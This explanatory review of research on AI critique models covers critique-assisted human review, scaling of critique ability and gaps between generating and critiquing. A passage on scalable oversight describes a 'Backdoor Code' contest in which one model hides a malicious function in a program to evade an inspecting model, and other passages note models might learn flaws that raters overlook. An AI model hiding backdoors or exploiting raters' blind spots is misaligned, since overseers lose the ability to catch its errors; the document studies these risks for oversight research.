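When one model writes the critique and another revises, the score reflects both models. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) varied the author, the critic and the reviser one at a time, trying six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and keeping the other two at Qwen3-32B. The tasks were planning, summarising, logic puzzles, program optimisation and story-writing. On planning, results varied by 9 points with the critic's size and by 32 with the reviser's. On program optimisation, they varied by 4 points with the critic's size and by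 50 with the reviser's.

Critiques can differ in quality without much affecting the outcome, as one planning problem shows. A traveller has to meet Ronald for 75 minutes and Nancy for 30, each during the hours they are free. The draft plan gives Ronald only 60 minutes and starts Nancy's meeting before she is available. The smallest critic noticed only Ronald's problem, and the largest noticed both. But a strong reviser may well spot Nancy's problem while rearranging the plan, and a weak one may fail to fix it even when the critique mentions it.

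Weak revisers also made some answers worse. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revised answers were worse than the originals. Yang and colleagues read 50 cases in which the smallest reviser made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser changed parts of the answer that were already right. In the other nine, the critique was misleading, and the small reviser followed it while the large one ignored it. A tester who saw only the final score would have attributed all 50 failures to the critic.

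Adding even the smallest critic improved on their baseline of direct revision by about 5 to 11 points on the four tasks with percentage scores. Saunders and colleagues found a weaker benefit from critiques. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters also needs little computation compared with a 32-billion-parameter reviser.

In open-ended writing, a capable reviser may improve an answer without following the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of the critic and the reviser separately on writing tasks. When a larger critic replaced a smaller one, with the first answer and the reviser unchanged, a model judge rated the critiques higher, but on average the reviser followed them little more closely and the answers improved little more. When a smaller and a larger reviser received the same critique, the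 larger one followed it more closely and improved the answer more. A critique that scores well on its own may therefore add little to a revision.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a score that traces the effect of each critique. A model judge reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique points to a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it and whether that aspect of the answer improved, and gives a final score from 1 to 10. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on this score led to better writing than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. The score still relies on a model judge, so it shares such judges' problems with length and taste.

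A tester can also measure how much a given reviser could gain from an ideal critique. In *RefineBench* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B revised its own answers over five rounds, and its pass rate stayed at about 5%. When the researchers gave it the complete checklist they used for grading, its final pass rate was 43.6 percentage points higher, so it could repair many of its answers once it knew what was missing. If a reviser barely improves even with the checklist, a low revision score is weak evidence that the critic is poor.

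Finally, some procedures mix critique with other sources of improvement. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests critiques on two fixed models that sample several candidate answers, select among them and edit. It compares the result with a single direct answer, so any gain could come from the sampling and selection as well as the critiques.

### Whether critiques help human reviewers

When no program can check a piece of work, critiques can be scored by whether they help people review it better. Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to list as many faults in a summary as they could find. Assisted labellers also saw up to eight critiques written by the model, sorted by how helpful the model rated them, and could adopt one with a click and then edit it. For each passage, six labellers each reviewed one summary, with or without assistance. The summary was either written by a model, written honestly by a person,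 or deliberately misleading. None of the labellers had seen the passage before, and they could take as long as they needed.

Assisted labellers found about 50% more faults than unassisted labellers and took only slightly longer. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model's summaries, while unassisted labellers did so in 54%. Their average rating of the model's summaries was 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from unassisted labellers. The flaws in the misleading summaries were recorded, which helps to show whether the extra complaints were real.

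| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported faults that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Each detection rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference between them is about 2.5 times its own standard error. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The share of reported faults that were valid stayed about the same, so the critiques did not make people noticeably more gullible. But assisted labellers reported more faults overall, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, which would mean more false alarms for someone who had to act on each report.

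The gain may also depend on the task. Saunders and colleagues first asked people to compare answers, but found that harder to work with. They chose fault-finding partly because they thought it would be the easiest task for measuring the effect of assistance. Developers usually ask raters to choose the better of two answers, and finding more faults doesn't guarantee that a rater will choose correctly.

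McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a code review written by CriticGPT and let them edit it. Contractors often kept the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. On code with natural bugs, the assisted reviews were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented flaws and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone.

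The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false comments from the model's review. This worked better than adjusting CriticGPT's length setting, which reduces false claims but also makes the model miss more bugs. Researchers have to test the critic alone as well as the person alone to see a benefit like this. If the CriticGPT researchers had compared only assisted and unassisted contractors, they would have seen a large gain in comprehensiveness but not that the model could reach the same level by itself.

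Developers assist raters to train better models, but McAleese and colleagues did not test whether assistance has that effect, again because of the expense. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but acknowledged that it might not, because a critic may remove some human biases and introduce others. If every contractor sees suggestions from the same critic, they will tend to make the same mistakes, which a model in training could learn to exploit more easily than scattered ones.

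## How critique ability changes with model size

Critics can help people supervise other models only if they keep up as those models grow, so several research groups have compared critics of different sizes. Their results depend on how they define size and on whose answers the critics read.

### What counts as size, and whose answers to test on

Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training. This count can be misleading even within one model family. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B uses all 8 billion. McAleese and colleagues measured size by the computing power used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, expressed as a fraction of GPT-4's. Saunders and colleagues ordered their five models by loss, a measure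 of prediction error. Among models that they could compare directly, loss fell fairly reliably as the number of parameters rose.

None of these measures covers what happens after pre-training. A developer can train a model to write critiques or let it reason at length before it answers, and either may improve its critiques without making the model bigger. A chart that ranks critics from several developers by size mixes these effects with the effect of size.

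A tester also has to choose which models' answers the critics read. When models critique their own answers, larger models have a harder task because their remaining mistakes are subtler. Giving every critic the same answers removes this difference. Testing every size of critic on answers from every size of model allows both comparisons. In this invented example, each number is the share of flawed answers for which the critic writes a helpful critique.

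| | Small model's answers | Large model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small critic | 40% | 20% |
| Large critic | 70% | 45% |

The large critic beats the small one by 30 points on the small model's answers and by 25 points on the large model's. But self-critique improves only from 40% for the small model to 45% for the large one. A developer choosing a critic for an existing model can compare critics down that model's column. The self-critique scores, on the diagonal, indicate whether critiques keep pace with answers as models grow.

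### Self-critique as answers improve

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared summarisation models of different sizes. Contractors found no fault in fewer than 15% of the summaries by the weakest models and in more than 30% of those by the strongest. Even when contractors had found a fault, summaries by larger models were harder to critique. Larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, so their improvement at critiquing more than made up for the added difficulty.

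Saunders and colleagues found that the share of summaries with a helpful critique rose with model size, whether they counted all summaries or only flawed ones. The choice could have changed the result. Suppose a small model writes 85 flawed summaries out of 100, a large one writes 70, and each produces a helpful critique of 42 of its flawed summaries. The share with a helpful critique then rises from 49% to 60% of flawed summaries but stays at 42% of all summaries.

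Another problem is that a summary counted as flawed only if a contractor found a fault in it. If larger models make more mistakes that contractors overlook, summaries with only those mistakes are left out of the flawed group, and the larger models' self-critique looks better than it is. The training examples also included more critiques of larger models' answers, though the researchers thought this had little effect.

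On the synthetic tasks, where a program judged the critiques, the trends for flawed answers were generally similar but less clear. Saunders and colleagues concluded that they had "no strong reason" to believe that the improvement in critiques with scale was a fundamental trend. Their models had learned by imitating human examples, and the researchers did not know whether the trend would hold if both answers and critiques were trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a rater likes, so it could push a model towards flaws that neither the rater nor the critic notices.

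### Verdicts near chance below the largest model

Luo and colleagues published less encouraging results in 2023. They gave their fixed set of right and wrong answers to several sizes of PaLM-2 and of Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2. These models had only been pre-trained, so the researchers showed them worked examples of critiques. They also tested ChatGPT, but only for reference, because OpenAI had not disclosed its size and had trained it to follow instructions.

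On school maths and general knowledge, every model of medium size or smaller scored about as well as guessing, and only PaLM-2-L, the largest, did clearly better. On code, even PaLM-2-L judged only 54.14% of the answers correctly. With about 1,000 answers in the code test, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so its true accuracy is probably above 50%. But the answers come from fewer than 164 problems, and answers to the same problem are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than 1.6 points.

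Luo and colleagues also tested critics on answers by other sizes of PaLM-2. Larger models were generally good at judging smaller models' answers, which the researchers attributed to small models making more obvious errors. Self-critique improved with size on maths but stayed near chance on general knowledge at every size, so a larger model isn't necessarily better at noticing its own misconceptions.

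These results are mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old and were not trained to follow instructions, so the results probably understate what models of the same size can do. But Luo and colleagues also concluded more generally that critique is an emergent ability.

### Whether critique ability appears suddenly

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an ability is usually considered emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. If critique ability emerges this way, developers can learn little about larger models by testing small ones. If it grows gradually, they can test a few small models and extrapolate.

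The main objection to claims of emergence comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their argument that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics" make steady progress look sudden. Verdict accuracy is such a metric because each verdict is either right or wrong. Suppose critics of increasing size read a flawed answer and each assigns a probability to its being incorrect. If that probability rises steadily with size, the verdict still switches abruptly from "correct" to "incorrect" when it passes 50%.

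| Critic | Probability of "incorrect" | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.30 | wrong | 0.98 |
| Small | 0.39 | wrong | 0.74 |
| Medium | 0.48 | wrong | 0.54 |
| Large | 0.57 | right | 0.37 |

The Brier score adds the squared errors of the probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", so lower is better. For the smallest critic it is (1 − 0.30)² + (0 − 0.70)² = 0.98. As the critics get larger, the probability they give the right verdict rises in equal steps and the Brier score falls steadily, but the verdict itself is wrong for the three smallest critics and then right. Over many answers the jump would be less abrupt, because the probability would cross 50% at different model sizes for different answers.

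Guessing hides early progress too. If a critic knows the right verdict for a share k of the answers and guesses on the rest, its accuracy on an evenly split set is

k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.5 + k ÷ 2.

A critic that could judge 4% of the answers and guessed on the rest would score 52%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on a test with 1,000 answers. By the same calculation, PaLM-2-L's score of 54.14% corresponds to judging about 8% of the answers. Some of the small models that seemed to have no skill may therefore have had a little.

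The objection does not explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) shows three text-writing tasks with sudden gains under every metric the researchers tried, including some that give partial credit. It concludes that all-or-nothing scoring "is not a complete explanation". *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the right choice all improved markedly once pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

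Part of the dispute is over how steeply scores must rise for an ability to count as emergent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses a rule that divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the median change in score from one model size to the next, and counts the ability as emergent if the result exceeds 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get (90 − 5) ÷ 10 = 8.5, far below 100, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

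All this evidence comes from tasks other than critique. Luo and colleagues scored only verdicts, so their results fit either account. They could have tested the objection by recording the probability each model gave to the right verdict, as anyone with access to a model's probabilities can. Progress looks gradual where researchers have trained models to detect flaws. McAleese and colleagues, for example, report that their classifiers for tampered code improved smoothly with scale.

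### Thirty times the compute

McAleese and colleagues compared the benefits of model size and critique training. They trained GPT-4-type models of several sizes as critics, without their search procedure, and compared them on the Human Inserted Bugs with ChatGPT models that were only prompted to write critiques. Larger models missed fewer bugs, but contractors substantially preferred the trained critics at every size. By extending the ChatGPT trend, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to miss as few bugs as the trained critic.

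Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT's miss rate falls by 10 points with each tenfold increase in pre-training compute, and that the trained critic's miss rate is 15 points lower than ChatGPT's. ChatGPT would then need 10^1.5, or about 32, times the compute to match the critic. If its miss rate fell by 8 points per tenfold increase instead, it would need about 75 times the compute, and if it fell by 12 points, about 18 times. McAleese and colleagues call their extrapolation naive, and it depends on a trend measured on smaller models continuing well beyond them.

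The figure also refers to compute, not parameters. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. If a developer increased both by the same factor, 30 times the compute would mean only about 5.5 times the parameters.

The 30-fold estimate applies to bugs like those the critic had trained on, which contractors had also filtered against earlier critics. It does not measure the value of critique training in general, because on natural bugs the same critic could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT.

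### Training critics of several sizes

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, tested a training method called SCRIT on several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The model first writes practice critiques of maths solutions while it can see a correct reference solution. It then checks the corrected solution at the end of each critique and discards the critique if it finds an error. Finally, it trains on the remaining critiques with the reference solutions removed, so that it learns to critique without them.

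The researchers used two scores. Correction accuracy is the RealCritic score, averaged over three sets of answers: one all wrong, one about half wrong, and one written by Qwen2.5-72B itself. The location score adapts the harmonic mean from ProcessBench and requires the critic to both name the first wrong step and correct the solution.

| Critic | Correction accuracy | Location score |
|---|---|---|
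| 1.5 billion parameters, trained | 41.7% | 12.5% |
| 7 billion, trained | 51.2% | 29.9% |
| 32 billion, before training | 53.9% | 35.8% |
| 32 billion, trained | 56.5% | 41.5% |
| 72 billion, before training | 53.0% | 37.8% |
| 72 billion, trained | 58.3% | 45.1% |

Both scores rise with size among the trained critics, but the location score rises far more in relative terms, partly because a critic that approved every answer would score 0 on location but about 38% on correction. It would get 0% on the wrong answers, about 50% on the mixed ones and perhaps 64% on Qwen2.5-72B's. The smallest critic's 41.7% on correction is therefore only slightly better than approving everything.

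The gains also shrink as the critics grow. The location score rose by about 8 points per doubling in size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and by 4 to 5 points per doubling from 7 to 72 billion. Three sizes are too few to fit a reliable curve, but the scores show no sign of an ability that appears only at the largest scale.

Before training, the 72-billion-parameter model was slightly worse than the 32-billion-parameter model at correction and only 2 points better at location. Training the smaller model added 2.6 points on correction and 5.7 on location, which put it above the untrained larger model on both. Training added even more to the larger model, so a developer with enough computing power would want to train the larger one.

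Both the number of practice critiques and the way the researchers produced them affected the results. The first 10,000 critiques raised the 72-billion-parameter model's correction accuracy from 53.0% to 56.8%, and another 160,000 raised it only to 58.3%. Tang and colleagues also tried training on critiques of bugs that a model had inserted into correct solutions. With 170,000 of those, correction accuracy was 49.0%, below the untrained model's 53.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to the inserted bugs being simple and repetitive. A study that trained its critics on such data would underestimate how much training can help.

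### Models of the same size that differ widely

Models of the same size can score very differently at critique. In the benchmark by Lan and colleagues, three models with 13 billion parameters scored 32.3, 40.4 and 48.5 on one measure of feedback, while GPT-4 scored 76.1 and Google's PaLM 29.6. The model that scored 48.5 is a reward model, which writes no critique, so this measure reflects how well a model grades answers. Its ranking may not hold for written explanations.

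A small model can also beat a much larger one from another developer. In *CriticBench* (2024), the later of the two benchmarks with that name, Mistral-7B outperformed Vicuna-33B. Only Mixtral-8×7B and stronger models corrected answers effectively, meaning that they scored higher after correction than they did by answering the questions themselves. This apparent threshold is not evidence of a sudden change in ability, because a model that improves gradually will also cross it at some point.

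### Objecting without being asked

In all these tests, the model is asked to find faults. But users often make mistakes in their questions without asking for a check, so the model has to object unprompted. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,146 such inputs, most of which include images. In one example, the user asks the model to identify a structure in the skull base but supplies a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 answered confidently, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the mismatch and asked for clarification.

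As in RPCBench, three models judged whether each reply objected and, if it did, rated its diagnosis and its response from 0 to 2. The ratings are halved to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the detection rate times their ordinary average, instead of their harmonic mean. Qwen3-VL-235B detected 60.0% of the flaws and had ratings of 1.47 and 1.69, so its score was 0.600 × (0.735 + 0.845) ÷ 2 = 0.474, or 47.4 out of 100.

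| Family | Parameters | Detection rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 53.3% | 38.7 |
| | 30 billion | 55.0% | 40.4 |
| | 235 billion | 60.0% | 47.4 |
| Gemma-3 (Google) | 4 billion | 18.6% | 10.0 |
| | 12 billion | 27.0% | 18.1 |
| | 27 billion | 25.9% | 17.6 |

Scores differ by less than 10 points within each family but by more than 30 between some families. The smallest Qwen model outscored every commercial model in the test, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 35.4 and GPT-5.1 at 29.6. Li and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains a family matters more than model size.

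Larger Qwen3-VL models still seem to critique better, but the evidence depends on how one measures size. The 30-billion-parameter model uses fewer parameters per token than the 8-billion one, so critique ability doesn't rise steadily with the number of parameters used per token. In Gemma-3, the largest model did no better than the middle one.

The ranking may reflect willingness to object more than skill at finding flaws. Differences in overall score came almost entirely from the detection rate, and GPT-5.1 explained the flaws it reported better than any Qwen model did (1.79 against at most 1.47). Every input was flawed, as in RPCBench, so the Qwen models' lead may come partly from a tendency to object that would cause false alarms on sound inputs.

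### Size and reasoning time

Reasoning models can spend more computation on an answer without having more parameters, which adds another variable. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Tang and colleagues used as a comparison, had a location score of 58.9%, about 14 points above the trained 72-billion-parameter critic. Its average correction score was only about 3 points higher. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning time, because OpenAI trained o1-mini differently and has not published its size.

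The evidence on unprompted criticism points the other way. In Li and colleagues' test, ordinary versions of Qwen3-VL outscored models that reason at length. For five reasoning models, the judges also read the reasoning that came before the reply. These models noticed 42% to 51% of the flaws while reasoning but objected to only 15% to 40% in their replies. On average, they left out 46% of the flaws they had noticed, and GLM-4.6V and Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision left out more than 60%. More reasoning therefore helps little if the model still answers the faulty question.

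*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), an earlier text-only benchmark from the same group, found a similar result with 15 models. Models that reasoned well were not always good at criticising faulty premises, and most relied on being explicitly asked to look for errors. Reasoning time may therefore matter more for a critic told to review than for an assistant that must decide on its own whether to object.

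Extra computation can also go into writing the answer. McAleese and colleagues paired correct and incorrect programs for hard competition problems and asked contractors to pick the correct one. They had to sample many attempts to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. One critique of each program did not significantly help the contractors, and the researchers suspect this was because they had used much more computing power to find the programs than to criticise them. They did not test whether giving the critic more would have helped. A fair test of reasoning time should therefore report the computation used for both the critiques and the answers.

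### When overseer and author both improve

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a contest between two models. One, the overseer, tries to catch a problem, and the other tries to get past the overseer. Each model gets a separate Elo score for each role. The researchers plot both scores against the model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies.

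They assume that skill at a task stays flat below some level of general capability, rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the task. If g is general capability, the skill between the two plateaus is

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where E₁ is the skill on the lower plateau, g₁ is the level at which improvement begins and α is the slope. With only a few models on either side of g₁, a gradual rise of this kind could look like a sudden one.

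Whether oversight keeps up then depends on the overseer's slope and its opponent's. Suppose the two are evenly matched, and both gain 100 points of general capability. If the overseer's slope is 0.2 and the opponent's is 0.8, the overseer gains 20 points at its task and the opponent gains 80. The overseer is then 60 points behind, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 41%.

The effect of general capability differed a great deal between tasks. In debates, where a judge reads two models' arguments and picks the side it thinks is right, more capable models were usually better judges but not more successful debaters. On one of the four sets of debate questions, neither skill changed much with capability. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program. Attacking improved much faster with capability than inspecting, which barely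 changed.

Backdoor Code is the closest of these contests to critique, although an inspector only has to flag a program, not explain what is wrong with it. Stronger attackers won more often because their backdoors more often worked, which the rules required. Their backdoors were no harder to notice. Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models' flaws were harder to critique. Backdoor Code may not have had enough subtle flaws to show the same effect, because the backdoors only had to pass automated tests and many would have been obvious to a person.

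## Whether models critique worse than they generate

Larger models write more helpful critiques, but they also write better answers, so a rising critique score doesn't show that critiquing improves as fast as answering. To test that, researchers have to compare the two skills in the same model. They disagree about which skill should be stronger, and answers and critiques usually aren't scored on the same scale.

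### Why checking might be easier, and why it might not

Saunders and colleagues argue that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, and compare this to a distinction in complexity theory between problems a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly. One of the 3-SAT puzzles in their study has nine true-or-false variables, so a solver may have to try many of the 512 possible assignments. A checker only has to read the clauses until one fails. In their example, the answer sets g to true, f to false and a to false, but one clause requires g to be false, f to be true or a to be true, and a critique that names this clause is complete.

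Checking an answer is easier than producing one for some tasks but not for others. Checking a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file, normally means computing it again, which takes as much work as producing it did. Finding a file that gives a particular hash is extremely hard, but checking a proposed file is easy. Saunders and colleagues also give everyday examples of both cases. Most people can criticise a poor story plot more easily than they can write a good one, but somebody may know how to smile for a photograph without being able to explain why another person's smile looks false.

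On the other hand, Luo and colleagues expected self-critique to be hard because a model able to detect a flaw would not have made it. This assumes that a model uses all the relevant information it has while writing, which is doubtful. A model writes its answer in order, so it may commit to a step before later steps reveal a problem. The argument works better for errors caused by false information the model has learned, because that information also affects its checking.

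That would explain why, in Luo and colleagues' tests, self-critique improved with model size on school maths but not on questions designed around common misconceptions. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, such as whether the answer requires a calculation.

### Putting the skills on one scale

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives the right verdict on 70% of answers. Its critiquing isn't necessarily better than its answering, because guessing would give the right verdict about half the time but would almost never solve a maths problem. Saunders and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring every skill by the quality of the answers that it leads to. They define three quantities:

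- G (generation) is the average quality of one answer by the model.
- D (discrimination) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it rates less likely to contain a flaw.
- C (critique) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges the critiques, and the answer with the less severe valid criticism wins.

For C, an invalid critique counts as the least severe. In the razor problem, suppose a model's two answers are 75 cents, which is wrong, and 25 cents, which is right. The model must criticise both, and its critique of the second is that it reads "25" instead of "25 cents". If its critique of the first is that it charges Heather for the free pack, the person rates that flaw as far more serious, and 25 cents wins. But if it gives the false critique about the coupon instead, the person rejects it. The nitpick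 about the right answer is then the only valid critique, so 75 cents wins.

The GD gap, D − G, is how much the model gains by judging its own answers. The GC gap, C − G, is how much it gains when a person uses its critiques. The CD gap, D − C, is positive when the model's judgements lead to better answers than its critiques do.

Choosing between two answers to the same question requires no verdict threshold. This helps because larger models write fewer flawed answers, so a threshold that suits one model's answers may not suit another's. The comparison also prevents a model from scoring well just by giving low ratings to every answer to a hard question, as it could if it rated answers to different questions.

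A negative GC gap would be a problem for developers who want to use critiques to train models. Suppose a model can write some good answers but can't explain what is wrong with its worse ones. A rater who relies on its critiques has no reason to mark down the worse answers, so training on those ratings could reward answers that only look good. Saunders and colleagues call this part of their argument highly speculative.

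### A worked example

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the two answers in each pair are independent. Both answers are then right in a quarter of the pairs, both are wrong in another quarter, and only one is right in the remaining half. The model's choice of which answer to keep matters only in that half.

| How the answer is chosen | Right choice in mixed pairs | Right answers overall |
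|---|---|---|
| At random (G) | 50% | 25 + 25 = 50% |
| By the severity of critiques (C) | 70% | 25 + 35 = 60% |
| By the model's own rating (D) | 80% | 25 + 40 = 65% |
| By a perfect judge | 100% | 25 + 50 = 75% |

The GD gap is 15 points, the GC gap is 10 and the CD gap is 5. Even a perfect judge gains only 25 points, because both answers in some pairs are wrong.

If a share p of the answers is right, and the model or person picks the right one in a share q of the mixed pairs, the share of right answers overall is

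p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

The CD gap is therefore 2p(1 − p) times the difference between the two values of q. For a stronger model with 90% right answers, only 18% of the pairs are mixed. If q is still 80% for the model's own ratings and 70% for critiques, the CD gap falls from 5 points to 1.8, although the model is no better at explaining the flaws it detects. When answers are simply right or wrong, testers who compare gaps across model sizes should also report q.

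Real pairs also contain one right and one wrong answer less often than the formula assumes, because both answers tend to be right when the question is easy and wrong when it is hard. This makes all the gaps smaller.

The scale matters too. Saunders and colleagues also use a win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting as half. For answers that are either right or wrong, the win rate is

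(1 + A − G) ÷ 2,

where A is the accuracy after choosing. In the example, D becomes 57.5% and C becomes 55%, so the CD gap shrinks to 2.5 points. Two studies could report gaps of 5 and 2.5 points for the same behaviour.

Detecting a small gap requires a large test. If the model's ratings and critiques are applied to the same pairs and their errors are independent, the 5-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points with 100 pairs and about 1.4 points with 1,000.

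### What Saunders and colleagues found

The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all, so on this measure critiquing doesn't lag behind answering. A model could improve on its own average answer by choosing between two attempts, and so could a person who chose between them using the model's critiques.

Critique lagged behind discrimination on some tasks. The CD gap was positive (discrimination was ahead) on summaries and 3-SAT, but negative on addition, alphabetical order and the RACE reading questions.

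On summaries, discrimination and critiquing both improved with model size, but critiquing stayed behind and the CD gap remained roughly the same. The GD and GC gaps may have grown slightly. On most of the synthetic tasks, the CD gap may have shrunk as models grew. RACE was the exception, but critiques there were already nearly as good as a perfect judge's, so the model had more trouble recognizing when to object than writing the critique.

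Models may have made some progress on summaries despite the constant gap. Stronger models wrote more faultless summaries, and by the formula above, a rise from 15% to 30% faultless would raise the share of mixed pairs from about 26% to 42%. If the gap in the share of faultless summaries stayed constant over that rise, the difference in q would have shrunk by roughly 40%. This calculation applies only to measures that count an answer as either faultless or flawed, and Saunders and colleagues also used ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons.

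Those measures all relied on contractors, who missed many flaws when they worked without help. Random oversights would make the gaps harder to see, but systematic ones could distort them, because a model that learned from the same contractors might come to prefer answers with flaws they overlook. This would raise D without making the answers better.

### Reasons a gap may mislead

D can be too high because a model may judge answers by their style. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a contractor's writing and know that their summaries tend to draw criticism. It could then pick the better summary without knowing what was wrong with the other. Programs generated the training examples for the synthetic tasks, so those tasks have no such cue.

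A separate experiment partly addresses this. The researchers took pairs in which a contractor had written one honest summary and one deliberately misleading one, and had their largest model pick the honest one. The model either rated the summaries directly or wrote critiques of each and rated how helpful the best one was. Writing more critiques per summary helped, but the gains levelled off, and critiques never did as well as the direct ratings. A contractor's personal style can't explain this difference if the same contractor wrote both summaries, though people may write differently when trying to mislead. The model may also have rated nitpicks as more helpful than critiques of severe flaws, which would put critiques at a disadvantage.

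C, on the other hand, can be too high because a person checks the critiques. Suppose a model has no idea which of two sums is wrong, so its own rating picks the right one half the time. It can still earn credit through critiques by guessing which digit is wrong in each sum. Any objection to the correct sum is invalid. Suppose its guess about the wrong sum identifies an actual error 40% of the time. In those cases the checker confirms the error and the right sum wins. In the other 60% neither critique is valid, and a random choice is right half the time. The right sum therefore wins in 40 + 30 = 70% of mixed pairs.

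Saunders and colleagues think this search effect explains the negative gaps on the synthetic tasks. They propose a version of C in which the model's own helpfulness rating replaces the checker. On summaries, it seemed to do about as well as the version with a person. They suspect it would fall below D on the tasks with negative gaps, but did not test this. They expect the search effect to be small for very large models, which should learn to predict which critiques a person will accept. Where the effect remains, they count it as a real advantage of involving a person.

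Critiquing could also beat discrimination for a better reason. Suppose no expert has noticed a common security flaw. A model trained on experts' labels of which programs are safe would learn to pass programs with this flaw, but a critic might point it out, and an expert could then confirm it.

Finally, a low C may only mean that the researchers didn't ask for critiques in the best way. Their models wrote one short critique directly after judging the answer flawed, without first working through the problem. A model that reasons first, or writes many critiques and keeps the best, might put more of its knowledge into words. A gap measured under one procedure therefore can't show that the model was unable to explain the flaw.

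Saunders and colleagues tested part of this objection by having the model write eight critiques of each summary. C rose when the model chose its most helpful critique for the person to judge, and rose further when the person saw all eight. Even then, critiques seemed to fall short of the model's direct ratings. The models date from 2022 and learned only by imitating people, so we can't infer from this result how wide the gap is in a model trained to reason at length.

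### Answering and judging across fifteen datasets

*CriticBench* (2024) directly compares how well models answer questions with how well they judge answers, and finds that they are better at answering in some subjects and at judging in others. It draws on 15 datasets covering maths, common sense, symbolic puzzles, programming and simple algorithms. Seventeen models answered the questions, judged about 3,800 answers written by eight models, and then tried to correct those answers.

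On maths and programming, the models generally scored higher for their verdicts than for their own answers. Their verdicts scored lower than their answers on the algorithmic tasks, such as counting the objects in a list or repeating words according to instructions. The researchers conclude that models judge well where a task depends on logic and poorly where it depends on detail.

That conclusion warrants caution because the researchers score answers by accuracy and verdicts by F1. About 52% of the answers in the benchmark are wrong, so a critic that flagged every answer as wrong would have an F1 of about 68%.

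| Model | Accuracy when answering | F1 for verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 45.2% | 25.8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 55.5% | 52.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, chat version | 51.5% | 59.9% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4 | 74.3% | 86.0% |

All of these models saw a few worked examples first. Only GPT-4 scored higher than a critic that flags everything would. On a hard maths set where a model answers 30% of the questions correctly, the model could appear to judge answers much better than it produces them, even with no skill as a critic. The difference between subjects may therefore be partly due to how hard the questions are.

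The table shows that training affects the two skills differently. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained largely on textbook-style material, answered more questions correctly than Vicuna-33B (45.2% against 42.3%), but its F1 for verdicts was half as high (25.8% against 51.8%). The chat version of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained further on human feedback, was 4 points worse than the original at answering and 7 points better at judging. Any gap between how well a model answers and how well it critiques may therefore reflect what its developer trained it to do.

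The wording of the request matters about as much. GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 69.9% when it gave only a verdict, but 51.4% when it analysed the answer first. GPT-4 fell less, from 81.6% to 78.8%. Judging without explaining also scored better on Saunders and colleagues' summaries. The drops in F1 may be partly because some models approve more answers after writing an analysis. Vicuna-13B flagged 22% of the answers when it gave only a verdict and 4.8% when it analysed them first, even though about 52% were wrong.

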